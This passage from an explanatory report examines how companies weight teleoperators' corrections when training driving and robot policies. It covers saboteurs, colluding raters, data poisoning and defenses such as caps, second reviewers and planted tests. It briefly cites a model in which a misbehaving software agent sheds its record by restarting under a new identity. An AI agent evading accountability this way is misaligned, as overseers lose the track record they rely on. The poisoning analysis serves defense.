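| Targeted saboteur | 200 | 12 | 0.939 | 0.461 |
| Careless | 160 | 40 | 0.797 | 0.061 |
| Right half the time | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Persistently bad | 10 | 190 | 0.054 | Below 0.001 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports across 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. The escalating score came first or second in 11 and beat the simple score in 10. A harsher rule, which removed any agent after one rejected report, did best in several settings where the bad agents were told to abuse the system. It also produced the worst result overall, worse than removing agents at random would have done, because honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports.

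These results support lowering trust faster, but the agents were breaking written rules that another model could check. Deciding whether a takeover was bad is harder. If reviewers caught only four of the saboteur's twelve bad takeovers, the escalating score would still be 0.87, and the other eight would keep most of their weight. A fall in trust is therefore more useful as a reason to recheck everything the operator has recorded than as a weight.

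Steep penalties hurt honest people who make ordinary mistakes. In the *Q-OIL* study, 30.1% of honest takeovers set the task back. If each of those counted as bad, a typical participant with 200 takeovers would have an escalating score of about 0.03. A company would have to reserve the steep penalties for severe errors, such as driving toward an obstacle, and treat clumsiness leniently.

Escalation also lowers an operator's score over time, even if the operator stays equally reliable. An operator who makes a severe mistake in 1% of takeovers would score 0.86 after 1,000 takeovers but only 0.40 after 10,000. Letting old mistakes expire would fix this. *MiniRep* (2026), a scheme for combining the answers of several software agents, cuts an agent's weight after suspicious behavior, imposes a cooldown of three tasks, and restores the weight after enough unsuspicious answers. A patient saboteur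 can regain trust in the same way.

### Trust that depends on the situation

An average over all takeovers hides harm that is limited to one kind of situation, so a company could keep a separate score for each kind. A teleoperator who packs boxes very well but handles glass suspiciously badly would then have a high score for boxes and a low score for glass.

The drawback is that each score rests on less evidence. If 200 takeovers are spread evenly over 20 kinds of situation, each score depends on only ten. An operator who handles all ten well might still have a true success rate of only about 70%. Pan and colleagues similarly say that ILEED, the method that can estimate expertise separately for each situation, gives estimates that are prone to bias when data are sparse.

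In a situation so rare that no operator has a record, everyone starts at 0.5. The veteran loses the advantage over the newcomers, and the policy brakes at 0.6 m/s² again, as it would with equal weights. That is better than not braking, but the dishonest operator is still in the majority. If the company uses each operator's overall score instead, the veteran's advantage returns.

### Colluding operators and false majorities

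When a company has no verified answers, it usually judges operators by whether they agree with one another. Dishonest operators can exploit this by agreeing among themselves. If only three people ever correct a particular situation, two of them can collude to make the third look unreliable.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how large such a group has to be in Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X rate notes that add context to misleading posts. The algorithm publishes a note if people with different viewpoints find it helpful, and it ignores raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time.

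Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. The filter worked well when there were few bad raters. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful, the filter stopped removing those raters and no helpful notes were published. The bad raters had shifted the consensus against which the algorithm evaluated them.

On Community Notes, raters who targeted only notes with a particular slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes, and other notes were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarized or chose what to rate by its slant, attackers making up as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. A minority can therefore defeat a consensus-based filter, and the damage can stay in one category. The percentages depend on how Community Notes works, so they can't be used to estimate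 how many operators could corrupt a driving policy.

The damage was also visible in the proportion of targeted notes that the algorithm published, which fell from about 20% to about 1%. An engineer who compared corrections by type of situation might notice a similar shift, such as operators suddenly accelerating where they used to brake. Rare situations have too few past corrections for that comparison.

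Numerical answers resemble steering and braking data more than ratings do. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied methods that give workers more weight the closer their numbers are to the weighted consensus. Malicious workers who answered at random did little damage. Those who coordinated did much more and ended up with higher trust weights than the honest workers, even though honest workers were in the majority on every targeted question. In the most damaging attack, the malicious workers knew the weighting formula and all the honest answers, which drivers would not know. The attack did less damage when they could see fewer of those answers.

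Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses that substantially reduced the error. One sorts the answers into groups, takes a weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages. But in the rare braking situation, most groups would consist of bad corrections, so the median would be bad too.

The other defense removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It assumes that the company knows an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. In the braking example, removing the dishonest operator would change the average by 2.4 m/s², so this defense would remove the right person. But the most influential worker may be honest. If one local driver had supplied twelve good corrections and other people eight bad ones, removing the local driver would also change the average by 2.4 m/s².

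One person with several accounts can imitate a group. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a related choice, in which a software agent that has misbehaved can either keep its identity and part of its standing or start again under a new identity with no track record. With the simple trust score, starting again is advantageous as soon as the score falls below 0.5, the score given to newcomers. The company could start newcomers lower, but it would then ignore honest newcomers, who may be the only people driving in a newly opened area.

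Extra identities are harder to get in some jobs than in others. An employer can link each login to a person on the payroll, and a driver who wanted three votes would need three cars or two people willing to help. Crowdsourced teleoperation through a phone and a browser would be much easier to abuse unless the company verified identities. Verification costs money and requires honest contributors to hand over personal information.

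### Capping one person's training share

A cap limits the harm that even a highly trusted operator can do. The cap has to apply within each kind of situation, because the twelve bad corrections make up only 0.06% of the whole dataset and would fall below any reasonable overall limit.

Suppose the eight honest corrections came from four operators, two each, and nobody may supply more than 25% of the weight for a situation. The twelve bad corrections then count as much as 2.67 honest ones, and the average becomes

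(8 × −3 + 2.67 × 1) / (8 + 2.67) = −2.0

With the cap, the policy brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 0.6, and the company doesn't need to know who was dishonest. But if the saboteur had split the twelve corrections evenly among three accounts, each account would supply 20% of the weight, so the cap would have no effect and the policy would brake at 0.6 m/s² again.

A cap of 25% also requires at least four operators, since the shares must add up to 100%. If only one teleoperator looks after a shop, the company would have to discard that person's corrections, dilute them with other data, or suspend the cap where one person has the most influence. Even with enough operators, a cap discards work by the most active people, who are often the most experienced.

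### Asking a second operator

For a rare situation, the company could hold back each correction until a second operator watches the recording and independently chooses an action. If reviewers rejected 90% of the bad corrections and 10% of the good ones, about 1.2 bad corrections and 7.2 good ones would remain on average. The policy would then brake at about 2.4 m/s². These rates are invented, but the calculation shows how an imperfect reviewer could help more than a long personal record.

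Software should choose the reviewer at random, so a dishonest operator can't send corrections to a friend. If 5% of reviewers were colluding, about one bad correction in twenty would reach one of them. Random choice protects less when all the reviewers work for the same supplier and follow the same bad instruction.

The extra labor is manageable if the company can identify the rare cases. If 2% of 100,000 takeovers were rare and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours. But a reviewer watching a video can't feel the car slide and may not know what a passenger said, and honest people may disagree about the right action. Holding back disputed corrections also delays fixes for situations the policy handles badly.

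Sometimes no qualified second person exists. In a simulation by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman reduced the number of such comparisons by asking teachers about pairs of similar recordings. This raised the average reward on the walking task from 890 to 950 but lowered it on a pole-balancing task from 756 to 580, possibly because similar pairs were less informative. A carmaker has less freedom to choose its questions, because the policy has to handle whatever happens in traffic.

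### Planting tests with known answers

A company can also test operators on scenes where experts have already agreed on which actions are acceptable. Operators who collude can't change these answers the way they can change how often operators agree with each other. Teleoperators could receive these scenes in a simulator during ordinary shifts, without knowing which ones were tests.

The handful of expert checks that Pan and colleagues used wouldn't reveal one person's bad habit in one situation. If a saboteur misbehaved in just one of 500 kinds of situation, testing 50 kinds chosen at random would have a 10% chance of including it. If the engineers chose those 50 from the 100 most dangerous kinds, and the saboteur's was among the 100, the chance would rise to 50%.

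The tests are expensive to design and update, and they take operators away from real work. An operator who learned to recognize them could pass them all and still sabotage real takeovers. Private drivers are even harder to test, since a carmaker can't stage hazards for its customers on public roads.

### What honest dissenters lose

Rewarding agreement can penalize the local driver described earlier, who brakes early for a badly marked crossing while most others brake late. Suppose other people's actions support 180 of this driver's takeovers and contradict 20, all at the crossing. If the company treats disagreement as error, the driver's simple score is 0.90 and their escalating score is 0.22. The escalating score is lower than the targeted saboteur's 0.46, and it would reduce the local driver's influence everywhere, including on roads where nobody disputes their judgment.

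The same can happen to a skilled minority with a different style. A teleoperator who grasps objects from the left may work as quickly and safely as colleagues who grasp from the right. A consistency score would rate this person as unreliable, and over time the policy would lose examples of what might be the only method that works when something blocks the right side.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured this problem among people who label data. They applied three common filters to two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless or dishonest annotators, known as spammers. One contained judgments of harmful language by 123 people, and the other contained survey answers from 207 online workers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the rest. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of the annotators,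 although spammers made up 15% of one group and 19% of the other. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming nobody was a spammer.

Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest annotators. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made them more consistent than honest people. The filters might do better on driving, because safe responses to a stopped car vary less than opinions about language and working conditions. But many takeovers concern things like following distance and lane choice, where competent drivers also differ.

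A fairer system would treat disagreement as a reason to review the recording, and would lower trust only after a reviewer confirmed an error. It could also accept several answers to each test and let operators explain unusual actions, although a saboteur could offer explanations too. These measures take more work than automatic scoring, but without them the company risks discarding the corrections that would most improve its policy.

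### Which bad operators weighting stops

Trust weighting works against operators who behave badly often enough for it to show in their record. It can sharply reduce the influence of an operator who is careless throughout the job, acts at random or persistently sabotages tasks, provided that identities are stable and either most other operators are honest or the company has verified answers. The simple score penalizes even these operators only mildly, because someone who is right half the time keeps a weight of 0.5. To reduce their influence sharply, the company would need to use an escalating score or exclude the worst operators.

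Trust weights do not reliably stop an operator who behaves well except in one rare situation, where they do harm. A trusted insider can gain influence from the weights, and a colluding group can use them against honest people. Capping each operator's influence in a given situation and getting an independent second label protect better against a lone insider, because neither depends on the insider's past behavior. If a colluding group also controls the second labels, the company needs answers from outside the group, such as planted tests or a check of what each action would have caused.
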